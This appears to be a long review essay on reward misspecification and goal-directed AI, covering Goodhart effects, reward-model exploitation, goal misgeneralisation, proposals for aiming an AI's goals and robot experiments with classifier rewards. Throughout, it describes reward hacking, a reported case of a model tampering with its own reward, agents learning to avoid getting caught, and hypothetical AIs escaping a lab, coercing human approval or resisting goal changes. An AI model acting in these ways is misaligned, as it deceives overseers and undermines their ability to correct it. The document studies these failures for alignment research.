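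The result doesn't depend on the KL penalty alone. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all the plans whose score is at least t. If the error X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as t grows,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

so selection by score becomes no better than no selection. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and V has no upper limit, the average of V instead grows without limit.

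Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, which has no heavy tail, V is normally distributed with variance 1. The score has a normally distributed error with average 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise, so it is right on average at every true value. Yet plans that score above 6 are over a million times more likely to be mediocre plans with a large error than plans truly worth more than 6, and the average true value at the top tends to 0. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies Goodhart effects without assuming independence.

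Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found that the scores appeared mostly light-tailed, although they could not search every possible text. Others have still measured overoptimisation in such models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and value are not independent.

The household robot's classifier returns a probability, which can't exceed 1, so heavy tails could arise only if the designers converted it into something unbounded, such as log-odds. Limiting the score rules out catastrophic Goodhart in Kwa's sense but does not prevent exploits. In the best-of-N example, a search through 10 million plans still ends with an exploit even if every score lies between 0 and 1, because the plans the classifier overrates do the woman no good.

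## Three ways to attach the score to an agent

An optimiser can exploit a classifier's errors only if somebody has connected the two. The defender of Yudkowsky's position on LessWrong had asked how anyone would do that for an AGI. Engineers could use the classifier's score to reward the household robot during training, have the robot compare plans by score each time it acts, or look for the concept of happiness inside the robot's own model of the world and make that its goal.

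### Training on the score

The robot's policy is a network that takes in a frame and returns a probability for each possible action. The robot acts for an hour while the classifier scores the frames. A training algorithm then changes the policy's settings, w, so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, the change for action a in state s is

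change in w = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here R is the return that followed the action, b is the usual return, α is a small number that sets the learning speed, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move w to make the action more likely.

Suppose w is a single number and the robot makes tea with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise tells a joke. At w = 0 it does each half the time. If tea brings a return of 0.9 when the usual return is 0.6, and α is 1, then w rises by (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.15 and the probability of tea rises to 54%.

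The return appears in this rule only as a multiplier, and the policy never receives it as an input. If engineers removed the classifier after training, the robot would still make tea as before. The rule doesn't determine whether the trained network represents the score, let alone aims at it.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that an agent trained with a reward usually won't aim at the reward. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't have both. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's calculations at those moments are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those calculations. Later the AI learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because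 training never strengthened any thought about the button. If the AI cares about clearing up by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the AI into an agent that no longer clears up.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its training environment, then training selects for reaching red things as much as for getting reward. Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but Turner denies that their conditions hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy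 itself.

If Turner is right, a robot trained with a classifier that scores posters at 0.99 may never hang one, because it never happened to do so in training. Even a robot trained with a faultless classifier may end up caring about tea. But his argument doesn't rule out exploits that the agent stumbles on while it is still learning. OpenAI's simulated arm learned its false grasp this way, presumably because some early attempts happened to look like grasps and people preferred them.

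The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as REINFORCE. He had already made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that compares plans by their predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

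Language models complicate the argument because they already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that training could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He still expects ordinary training not to produce reward optimisers, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That counts against a strong general drive to tamper, but an agent could also pursue reward without tampering. Researchers have no reliable way to tell that motive from others that lead to the same behaviour.

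It also matters whether the agent ever stops learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent has learned to aim for from the measure of success that shapes those aims. Once training ends, only the learned aims guide the agent. If an agent keeps learning, as people do, the measure of success continues to shape its aims while it acts on them. If the robot goes on learning from its classifier in the woman's home, it will have many more chances to come across the poster and learn from it.

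### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In the best-known case, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

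*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how such goals depend on an agent's training history. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, which they saw as colour images. Each training maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. This reward had none of the errors of a happiness classifier, so any odd preference had to come from how the agents learned.

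Three colours and four shapes gave 12 goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then retrained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108, each with its own training history. They then placed every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 attempts. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, so there were 24 objects and 276 pairs.

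The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though training had given them no reason to prefer one object of a pair over the other. By assigning one number to each object for a given agent, Brown and Young could predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had left out of the calculation. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most of all. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses would tend to favour a blue cross over a red ring, although its reward had never distinguished between shape and colour.

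Agents retrained on a different object also kept valuing features of the old one, even when those features were no longer related to reward. If both goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, which limited how much the agent came to prefer the new goal's other feature. Swapping the order of two training stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

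A household robot that first learned to tidy rooms and was later trained on a happiness classifier's score might keep tidying when the woman it serves would rather have company. To fix this, engineers would have to change the order or content of the training; making the classifier more accurate would not help.

There is some hope that they could do this deliberately. Brown and Young built a simple model with a few hidden variables, each of which changes during training in whatever direction would raise the reward. The model predicted agents' preferences well from their training histories alone, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This suggests that misgeneralisation follows regular patterns, at least in small mazes with a handful of colours and shapes. A household has far more features that could accompany reward, and nobody has a list of them.

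Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible AI that learns as the brain does, expects problems even if an agent generalises from its rewards very sensibly. In *Reward Function Design* (2025) he considers rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. A penalty for stealing then looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. He argues that the AI will learn to avoid getting caught, because undetected theft has benefited it every time. A camera-based happiness classifier has the same weakness, since it penalises only misery that the camera records.

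### Planning with the score

Engineers can avoid relying on whatever goal the training happens to instil by having the robot consult the classifier before it acts. The robot then repeats the following steps:

1. It proposes a set of plans, say 1,000 sequences of ten actions.
2. Its world model predicts the frames that each plan would produce.
3. The classifier scores the predicted frames, and the robot adds up the scores for each plan.
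4. The robot takes the first action of the best plan, records a new frame and starts again.

If ô₁ to ô₁₀ are the predicted frames, the robot chooses

best plan = the plan with the largest C(ô₁) + C(ô₂) + … + C(ô₁₀)

Annie Xie and colleagues carried this out in their 2018 paper *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*. They trained a classifier that could learn a new goal from a few example images of success. A real robot used the classifier to judge predicted images and arranged objects as the examples showed. This is a working answer to the defender's question about what to do with a classifier, for small tasks of this kind.

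Planning makes the agent's goal match the objective much more closely. If engineers replaced the happiness classifier with one for "this person is angry", the robot would start annoying the woman at once, without any retraining, whereas a policy that had learned from rewards would keep making tea. But planning also removes the protection that Turner described. The robot can choose to hang a poster even if it has never hung one before, as long as its world model can predict what the camera would show. The planner can therefore search directly for actions that exploit any weakness in the classifier.

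A planner that scores its own camera frames has another fault, which affects even harmless plans. Suppose frames of the woman's face average 0.8 and frames of the kitchen score 0 because they contain no happy person. If the robot makes tea for five minutes and then watches her enjoy it for five minutes at a perfect score of 1 per minute, its total is 5. Staring at her for all ten minutes totals 8, so the robot chooses that instead. Making tea scores higher only if the robot plans more than 25 minutes ahead.

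Looking further ahead is expensive. With ten possible actions a minute there are 10 billion ten-minute plans and 10²⁵ plans of 25 minutes. Engineers therefore often train a value function, V, to estimate the score that will follow after the last predicted frame:

worth of a plan = C(ô₁) + … + C(ô₁₀) + V(state after ten minutes)

In a ten-hour day, 590 frames remain after those ten minutes. If they average 0.8, V should return about 472. A 5% error in V would be about 24 points, while the classifier's scores for the ten predicted frames can add up to at most 10, so the robot's choice would depend mainly on V.

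This reopens the gap, because V is a learned function that generalises in its own way. Byrnes illustrates this with addictive drugs in *Reward Function Design*. A drug would strongly activate a person's reward system, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values override what their reward system would favour. Some people with alcoholism go further and take disulfiram, which in effect changes their reward function to agree with their values.

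People approve of this outcome because they share the values that won, but an AI's designers might not share the values that win in the AI. The true reward can correct a mistaken value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the agent has copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its reward function.

Training V until it matches the reward very closely is not an obvious remedy, because, as Byrnes points out, the agent's desires would then match the reward's mistakes too. For instance, if the reward includes human feedback, an agent might force people to approve of it by kidnapping their families. Stopping the training earlier would keep some of these mistakes out, but the agent's desires would then depend on the order of its experiences and on how it extends half-formed concepts to new cases. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a good way to avoid both problems.

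### Why a planner's utility function would have to be learned

Chess and Go have rules that decide who wins, but designers of an AGI have no such rules, even for a goal as simple as making paperclips. Scoring what the AGI sees would require them to know what a distant future full of paperclips looks like, and scoring what it believes would require them to know how a mind that does not yet exist will represent the world. A general planner would probably need to learn its utility function from examples, which brings the designers back to something like Hibbard's classifier.

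Some who accept this conclusion find it encouraging. They argue that engineers would train the utility function with the same methods and kinds of network as the world model, so both should cope about equally well with new situations. People could also correct a learned function by giving it more examples. If the planner pushed the function into a region where it breaks down, its scores there would be mostly noise, and the agent would act incoherently instead of skillfully pursuing an alien goal.

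The last of these hopes is the weakest. Critics reply that an agent acting optimally on any utility function behaves coherently, however odd the function is. Even a function that has broken down until it depends only on the agent's sensors gives the agent a stable goal. The robot will be useless but mostly harmless if the plan it rates highest is to wave a patterned cloth at its camera. But if that plan relies on the poster, the robot may stop the woman from taking the poster down.

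The comparison with the world model is also less reassuring than it seems. When the robot mispredicts the next frame, the real frame arrives a minute later and shows the mistake. No measurement of the woman's happiness arrives to correct a wrong score, so someone has to notice the error and label it. The world model may therefore keep improving in places where the utility function doesn't, though more examples would still help the utility function wherever people can judge them.

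Learning to predict rewards doesn't by itself give an agent the goal of obtaining them. A student may know that eating sweets after each study session will strengthen her habit of studying, and use that knowledge because she wants to study. Similarly, a robot could have an excellent model of its classifier and use it for a purpose other than getting a high score. The score becomes a planner's objective when the planner uses it to compare plans.

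### Redirecting a search inside the network

A large network might learn to plan internally, without engineers writing a planner for it, which would leave them no obvious place to attach the classifier. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes setting the goal inside the network, using tools from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. If those tools were good enough, engineers could find the AI's own concept of whatever they want it to pursue, find the part of the network that searches for ways to reach goals, and make that concept the goal of the search. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

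The happiness classifier would have a much smaller part in this design. Engineers might use labelled frames to locate the robot's own concept of happiness, which it had learned from predicting the world, and the robot would use that concept from then on. As with any attempt to read a model's variables, the engineers could pick out the wrong concept, such as the appearance of happiness.

The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts that correspond reasonably well to human ones, which Wentworth calls natural abstraction, and that it contains a general search process that can accept a new goal. If both assumptions hold, the method eliminates the inner alignment problem, since engineers set the internal goal directly. Wentworth says it leaves outer alignment unsolved, because someone still has to choose a goal that is safe to pursue. He wouldn't want to try the method in its current form on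 a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned AI had time to form.

Commenters mostly objected to the assumption about search. One pointed out that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and most of its intelligence would then lie in generating those ten. If all the robot's proposals are ways of tidying the living room, changing its final criterion to happiness will only make it choose the tidying plan that the woman likes best.

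Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, a traveller in a maze can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. He also pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. People have some way of searching that accepts new goals. The search may call itself to solve smaller problems, so engineers would change the goal of only the outermost call.

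The commenter accepted that a network could have this structure but still expected real systems to depend more on habits suited to their training. Another participant cited Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines a general search with shortcuts that are good only for winning, including tables of solved endgames. Those tables would be worthless to a player who wanted to have as many pawns as possible. A redirected AI might therefore be much worse at its new goal than at its old one, and lose out to AIs that nobody had redirected. Others answered that a system so specialised would not be an AGI, and that an AI might pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough.

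Wentworth's human example makes it quite plausible that a general search exists. The whole method depends on engineers being able to find one distinct part of a network that performs the search, and the example gives less support for that.

### Giving value to a concept

Byrnes has a related plan for an AGI that uses a world model and a value function. As *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes it, engineers evoke a set of representations in the part of the system that learns about the world, and then set the weights that decide how much value those representations have. Such an agent judges its thoughts by their value, and a plan is one kind of thought. In simplified form,

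value of a thought = sum over concepts of (weight of the concept × how strongly the thought involves it)

Byrnes compares the change to someone hearing their greatest hero say that the moon is wonderful. Afterwards everything connected with the moon seems more attractive, from moon posters to a career as an astronaut. Engineers would produce this change in an AI by editing it. They might play it videos about human flourishing, record which internal units become active and give those units a very high weight, perhaps setting all other weights to zero at first.

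This would deal with the poster fairly well. Suppose happiness has a weight of 10. The thought of bringing the woman tea might involve her happiness to a degree of 0.6 and so have a value of 6. The robot knows that a poster is only a picture, so the thought of hanging one might score only 0.1 and have a value of 1. But the degree to which a thought involves a concept is also a score from a learned function. A plan to replace the woman with a person bred to be permanently cheerful might score 0.95 and have a value of 9.5. The robot would still be searching for whatever activates its concept most strongly, as an optimiser does with an image classifier.

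The plan also has practical difficulties. The units that activate during a video may represent a person saying "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself. An AI that values only flourishing may neglect to charge its battery, so it has to learn that useful steps are valuable, but it might then come to want those steps for their own sake. Engineers must also make the edit after the AI has learned the concept but before it can hide its thoughts or resist.

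*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* rates Byrnes's plan as one of the two most promising, partly because the plan is specific and practical, but warns that plenty could go wrong. A low tax here means that making a system safe adds only a small burden. Byrnes is more critical in *My AGI safety research* (2025), where he writes that the plan has severe issues that may or may not be solvable. He dislikes how it clashes with continuous learning, because engineers give the AI a desire at one moment and must hope that the desire remains good after the AI learns new things and revises its concepts.

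Engineers could also combine an internal reading with ordinary reward. *Reward Function Design* suggests rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes that human social instincts are a rudimentary version of this, since people feel sympathy for a friend they believe is suffering far away. A reward that depended only on sight would stop once the friend was out of view. Similarly, the robot's reward could fall when the robot believed that the woman behind the poster was unhappy, whatever the camera showed. But training would then favour any internal state misclassified as belief in her happiness, so the reading would come under the same pressure as a classifier over frames.

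### Inferring a person's goals from the model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a design in which engineers write the search themselves and train a separate world model only to predict observations. One program looks through the world model for anything that behaves like an agent and picks out the operator, the person whom the AI should serve. Another infers the utility function that best explains the operator's behaviour. The search then looks for plans that this utility function ranks highly. With this design, engineers don't need to find a search process or a concept of happiness inside a network.

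The second program weighs two considerations. It prefers simple utility functions, and it prefers those at which the operator would be good. In its simplest form, the calculation is

probability of U ∝ 2^(−length of U) ÷ P(a random policy does better than the operator under U)

where the length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes U. Suppose the operator is the woman, who makes toast most mornings and sometimes burns it. One utility function says that she likes toast. It takes 20 bits, and a random policy would beat her at it one time in 1,000. Another adds exceptions under which she wanted every burnt slice to burn. It takes 35 bits, and a random policy would beat her one time in 10,000. The simpler function comes out about 3,300 times as probable, so the program concludes that she likes toast and sometimes makes mistakes.

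In this design, the AI works out what the operator wants instead of whether she is happy. It still needs a classifier to recognise which of the agents in its model is the operator. Chess programs, thermostats and even evolution may look more competent than a person and have simpler goals. If the classifier mistook one of them for the operator, the AI would get the wrong goal. People may also depart from any simple utility function so often that the best-fitting one is one they would never endorse.

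The proposal's only working example was tiny, with a few possible policies, environments and utility functions. Nobody knew how to identify separate agents or calculations inside a neural network's world model. A commenter asked why anyone with tools to do this would need such elaborate mathematics, when they could simply watch which set of preferences became active while the AI was talking to its operator.

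Writing the search by hand also didn't solve the inner alignment problem as fully as the three people behind the proposal had hoped. To run at a reasonable speed, the search would need learned shortcuts, and these might develop goals of their own. One of the three first thought inner misalignment was a minor issue for this kind of design, but later called it the main one. Another came to doubt that a design with a hand-written search would reach AGI.

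### Diamonds as a test of aiming

When the goal is happiness, it is hard to tell whether a proposal fails because the concept is unclear or because nobody can make an agent pursue it. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) removes much of the first difficulty by asking for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics clearly defines what counts as diamond.

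Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* also describes an easier version in which the computer stands outside the world it acts on and the agent doesn't face puzzles where others predict its decisions. The main remaining difficulty is probably ontology identification. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that designers might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them in the agent's model.

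The LessWrong critic's claim about crisp concepts is correct for diamond if the designers build the world model and give it a list of atoms, because a planner can then count the carbon atoms in each predicted future. If the agent learns its own model, someone first has to translate the definition of diamond into that model's terms.

Turner tried a different approach, in which nobody writes down a definition. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how fairly simple training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He sets aside the complexity of human values, so the outcome counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone. The AI doesn't have to make as many diamonds as possible, as long as it really acquires and produces them rather than pursuing an unrelated stand-in.

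The AI in Turner's story begins by learning to predict many kinds of data, which gives it a concept of diamond. It then imitates people who walk towards diamonds in a simulation. Next, reinforcement learning rewards it for getting near diamonds. The tasks become harder, from mazes to games of chess, and each ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner hopes the AI's decisions will come to depend on its concept of diamond. Once it is clever enough to understand its own training, it will want to protect this goal from further change.

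*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* disputes this. ("Shard" is Turner's term for a learned influence on an agent's decisions, active only in some situations.) An agent trained this way might care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds, without wanting there to be more diamonds. Turner replied that the agent could have such desires in addition to the one he wanted. He agreed that the desire for diamonds might not form properly and called this one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, but thought that fairly simple changes to the training would plausibly fix it.

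Brown and Young's maze results give each side some support. Their agents acquired lasting preferences for features of the objects they had learned to reach, and early preferences influenced later ones, which is roughly what Turner's account requires. But the features that mattered most were the ones the network learned easily, and the reward did not determine which those were.

Other critics doubted that people could reward the AI without error, even for diamonds. If the people giving rewards made predictable mistakes, such as rewarding a certain kind of fake, the AI could learn the pattern. Turner answered that the critics were comparing his rewards with a perfect reward function, when they needed to show how particular errors would change what the AI came to care about. This is fair while the AI cannot produce fakes on purpose, but the errors matter more once it can. By then, Turner is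 relying on the AI's existing desire for real diamonds to keep it from changing. One reader was not sure this would work, because an AI that keeps learning might replace its concept of diamond with stranger and more useful ones.

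## Classifiers as rewards for robots and game agents

Engineers have used classifier scores as rewards to train robots since at least 2018, on tasks such as pushing a mug onto a coaster. These tasks are much simpler than what people expect of an AGI, but a person can check whether the mug is on the coaster, so the experiments show how often a high score coincided with real success.

### Practice with a fixed classifier

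The simplest method, which Singh and colleagues describe before improving on it, has two steps:

1. A person collects images of the task and labels each one success or failure, and engineers train a classifier on them.
2. The robot practises, and for each camera image s it receives the reward log p(success | s), the logarithm of the classifier's probability.

The person finishes labelling before the robot starts to practise, so nobody has to label the tens of thousands of images the robot may record while it learns. Engineers also don't have to write a program that locates the mug from pixels.

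But the classifier was trained only on the images from step 1. During practice the robot reaches positions unlike any in those images, and the classifier wrongly labels some of them as successes. The learning algorithm then reinforces whatever the robot did to get there. According to Singh and colleagues, the severity of this problem depends strongly on the failures in the training set, and only a set covering every state the robot could reach would prevent it.

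The method was tested on a real robot arm whose only input was a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without creases, and slide a book into an empty slot on a shelf. With a fixed classifier, the arm failed all ten test trials of each task.

Exploitation is probably only part of the explanation. In a simulated door-opening task, a robot rewarded only for real success also failed in nearly every run. Such a reward gives the robot no information about which way to move until it succeeds by chance, and a classifier whose output jumps from near 0 to near 1 at its concept boundary gives little more guidance. Singh and colleagues therefore smoothed their classifiers by training them on blended images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image, for example, is labeled 0.7. Blending improved performance a great deal on two simulated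 tasks and slightly reduced it on a third.

### Questions about the best-scoring images

Singh and colleagues' first remedy for exploitation is to have a person label a few more images during practice. At fixed intervals, the algorithm picks the image that the classifier has scored highest since the person's last label. The person labels it as a success or not, and the algorithm adds the labeled image to the training set and trains the classifier a little further.

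Singh and colleagues found that the more usual choice, asking about the image the classifier is least certain of because the answer should teach it most, worked poorly. They needed a classifier that didn't reward failures, even if it wasn't accurate everywhere, and a failure that earns a large reward has, by definition, a high score. The robot also does much of the searching for these failures, because it is already trying to reach high-scoring states.

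If the household robot had discovered the poster of the laughing woman, asking a person about frames with uncertain scores would mostly turn up half-smiles and bad light, while asking about the highest-scoring frame would turn up the poster almost at once. The person would still have to recognise from the camera image that it was a poster. OpenAI's evaluators could not tell from the camera image that the hand only seemed to grasp the object.

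### The robot's own states as failures

VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, doesn't need a person to label failures at all. The person supplies only examples of success, and training repeats three steps:

1. The robot practises with its current policy.
2. The classifier learns to tell the examples, which have the label 1, from the states the robot has just visited, which all have the label 0.
3. The policy trains on the new scores.

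If the robot finds an exploit, images of it enter the training set as failures and the classifier learns to score them lower, even if nobody has noticed the exploit.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to tell the examples from the states of a robot moving at random. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. On average, it finished 2.71 metres from the target with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. In another, a simulated arm left a cylinder 0.25 from its target with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. VICE also did better on both tasks than a reward for actually being at the target, which gave final distances of 1.61 and 0.17, presumably because VICE's scores rise gradually as the target gets closer.

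VICE needed 500 examples of success for the crawling robot and 10,000 for the arm, which worked partly from images. To reduce that number, Singh and colleagues combined VICE with their questions. They gave the real arm 80 example images per task and measured how often it succeeded in ten trials:

| Task | Questions asked | Practice time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
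|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

With only ten trials, the perfect scores may overstate how reliable the combined method is, since a robot that succeeds three times in four still has about a 1 in 18 chance of ten successes in a row. But the gap between 0% and 100% is too large to be luck. The person answered questions about only 0.2% to 0.4% of the robot's steps.

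The experiments also support the idea behind Hibbard's proposal, that a recogniser can express a goal better than a formula. When Singh and colleagues rewarded the arm for bringing its gripper to the right position, it moved there in a straight line and didn't drape the cloth. The classifier could respond to the cloth itself. In the bookshelf task, where several slots were free, the arm usually chose the nearest one. If the engineers had told it to match a single picture, it would have carried the book to the slot in that picture wherever it started.

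### Real successes among the failures

VICE labels everything the robot does as failure, including its successes. The effect on an ideal classifier is easy to calculate. If training uses equal numbers of examples and visited states, the ideal score is

score(s) = p_ex(s) / (p_ex(s) + p_rob(s))

where p_ex(s) is how common the state s is among the examples and p_rob(s) is how common it is among the states the robot visits. Suppose the robot's successes look exactly like the examples and make up a fraction f of the states it visits. A success then scores 1/(1 + f). That is close to 1 at first, 0.91 when a tenth of the visited states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. A failure scores 0 throughout, because no example looks like it. The robot therefore still has a reason to prefer success, even though its best score has halved.

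Worse, a real classifier may find an irrelevant difference between the examples and the robot's successes. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this problem in GAIL, a method that trains an agent to imitate an expert and labels the agent's behaviour in the same way. At first, any successful attempt must be the expert's, because the agent always fails. Once the agent often succeeds too, the classifier can tell the two apart only by quirks of the expert's behaviour that have nothing to do with the task. In the extreme case, the agent's successes may score as low as its failures. VICE should have the same problem. For example, if the person photographed the book in afternoon light and the robot practises in the evening, the classifier may base its score on the light.

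Asking a person questions partly counteracts this. When the person confirms a success, the algorithm adds that image to the examples, which then include images from the robot's own practice. This may help explain why VICE did better with questions than without them, though Singh and colleagues did not test the explanation separately.

Early in training, the classifier can have the opposite fault of separating the robot's states from the goal so well that the robot soon gets almost no signal to learn from. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which also uses VICE, points out that telling a clumsy robot's states from the goal is much easier than reaching the goal, so engineers have to restrain the classifier.

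*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) points out a problem with even a perfect VICE classifier: its scores depend on where the person's examples came from. Suppose 70 of the 80 pictures show the book in the left slot and 10 show it in the right, and the robot reaches each slot in 5% of its states. By the formula above, the left slot scores 0.95 and the right slot 0.71, although both are equally good. Without further assumptions, the policy with the highest reward need not be the one most likely to succeed. A preference for one slot is harmless, but people photograph weddings and birthdays far more often than quiet contentment, so a household robot that learned from their pictures might push the woman towards parties.

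### Demonstrations, resets and people

The SERL software package of Luo and colleagues lets engineers choose between a fixed classifier, VICE and a hand-written reward. In 2024 it was tested on a real arm, and two of the three main tests used an ordinary classifier. The arm learned to fit a cable into a clip in 31 minutes, and to move an object from one bin to another and back in 105 minutes. It then succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. The arm also succeeded in every trial of the third test, inserting a component into a circuit board, but that result isn't evidence about classifiers because the engineers could calculate success from the gripper's position.

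In 2019 an arm with an ordinary classifier failed every trial. Luo and colleagues made no direct comparison that would explain the improvement since then, but their set-up suggests some reasons. A person first guided the arm through each task 20 times, and these demonstrations supplied half the data in every training update, so the robot had examples of real success to learn from before it could reach unusual positions. Each attempt at the cable task started within an area of 20 by 20 centimetres, and cameras on the wrist gave a close view. These conditions narrow the range of images that the classifier has to judge.

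Luo and colleagues also trained the arm only to imitate 100 expert demonstrations. Trained this way, it succeeded at the cable task about a fifth as often as it did after practising with the classifier, so the robot learned something from the reward that it couldn't learn by copying a person.

The tasks also make exploits rare. An arm that can only move its gripper above a small patch of table has few ways to fool a camera, since it can't print a poster or persuade anyone. Success at these tasks is also visible, so the camera image contains nearly everything the classifier needs, whereas a woman's happiness often isn't visible in the same way.

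Resets limit the harm from mistakes during training. Robots learn these tasks over many short attempts, and a person or an automated system restores the scene between attempts. In SERL, a second policy with its own reward can learn to do this, for instance by returning the object to its first bin. If the robot exploits the classifier in one attempt, the scene is restored before the next. Resets also keep the robot near the kinds of scene on which engineers trained the classifier. A household robot that spends an evening deceiving someone can't undo what it did, and its actions on one day change the situations it faces on the next.

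Besides supplying the labels, people chose tasks in which they could recognise success, and they counted the successes themselves. If Singh and colleagues had judged the robot arm by its classifier's score, an exploit would have looked like a success.

Luo and colleagues call the full range of reward specification an open question in robotics and warn that classifier rewards might not suit every setting.

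### General-purpose reward models

Training a new classifier for every task is laborious, and in 2025 and 2026 engineers have increasingly turned to vision-language models, which take images or video together with text. An engineer describes the task in words, and the model uses the robot's camera images to estimate how much progress the robot has made. This is closer to what Hibbard had in mind than a classifier for one bookshelf, since a single network can recognize a wide range of things. Several research groups have built models specifically for this purpose. *Large Reward Models* (2026) presents one and cites others, including Robometer and Robo-Dopamine.

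*RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots, with labels that people had checked. The most accurate was RoboReward 8B, a fairly small model trained specifically to judge robots. It beat much larger general-purpose models, whose accuracy varied a lot with the type of robot and the scene. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, both in simulation and on real robots.

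This last finding is evidence against extreme pessimism about classifiers. At least for present models and tasks, a classifier's accuracy on recorded examples is a useful guide to what happens when a robot trains on its scores. The finding doesn't show that this holds under much heavier optimisation, and *RoboReward* also warns that even small reward errors can affect what a policy learns.

Robots have already exploited general-purpose models used as rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and its only reward came from a vision-language model not trained for the task. The model often classified the task as complete before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during the robot's training, but the robot never completed the task.

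*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a reward model reports with the robot's actual success, which distinguishes two kinds of training failure. In the first, the model reports success when the robot has not done the task. In the second, the model correctly reports no success, but its reward signal is too weak for the robot to learn from. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, most failures were exploits, in which policies found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. With SOLE-R1, a model built to be a robot's sole source of reward, failures more often came from a flat or noisy signal.

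A weak reward signal is much safer than an exploited one, because the robot learns nothing in particular instead of becoming good at the wrong behavior. The comparison suggests that specialized training can shift a model from one of these faults towards the other. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer general models may judge progress better, but in these results broad knowledge of the world did not keep a model's score from being exploitable.

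All the models in the comparison made similar mistakes on individual frames. They missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave moderate progress scores when things merely looked right, such as when one object was close to another and lined up with it. A robot that can get a moderate score by holding the nut just above its peg has less reason to risk the final move.

### The Humans game

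In most robot experiments, engineers know that the policy exploited the reward model but not which concept the model had learned. In 2026, an alignment researcher built a small video game called Humans that is simple enough for people to determine which concept the model learned.

Little human figures flee onto the screen from the left, and the player saves them by getting them off the right-hand side. Figures that meet an obstacle mill about and soon die if they can't leave the screen. The player has two commands. "Drill" makes the figure furthest to the right drill through the obstacle just in front of it. "Explode" blows that figure up, which clears two blocks on either side but also kills any other figures nearby. Exploding a figure is almost never a good idea, so a large yellow frowning face appears as a reprimand when the player does it. The true reward is the number of figures saved,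 and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue.

The best strategy is to drill whenever a figure reaches an obstacle. Drilling takes a moment to recharge, but pressing the drill key repeatedly works almost as well.

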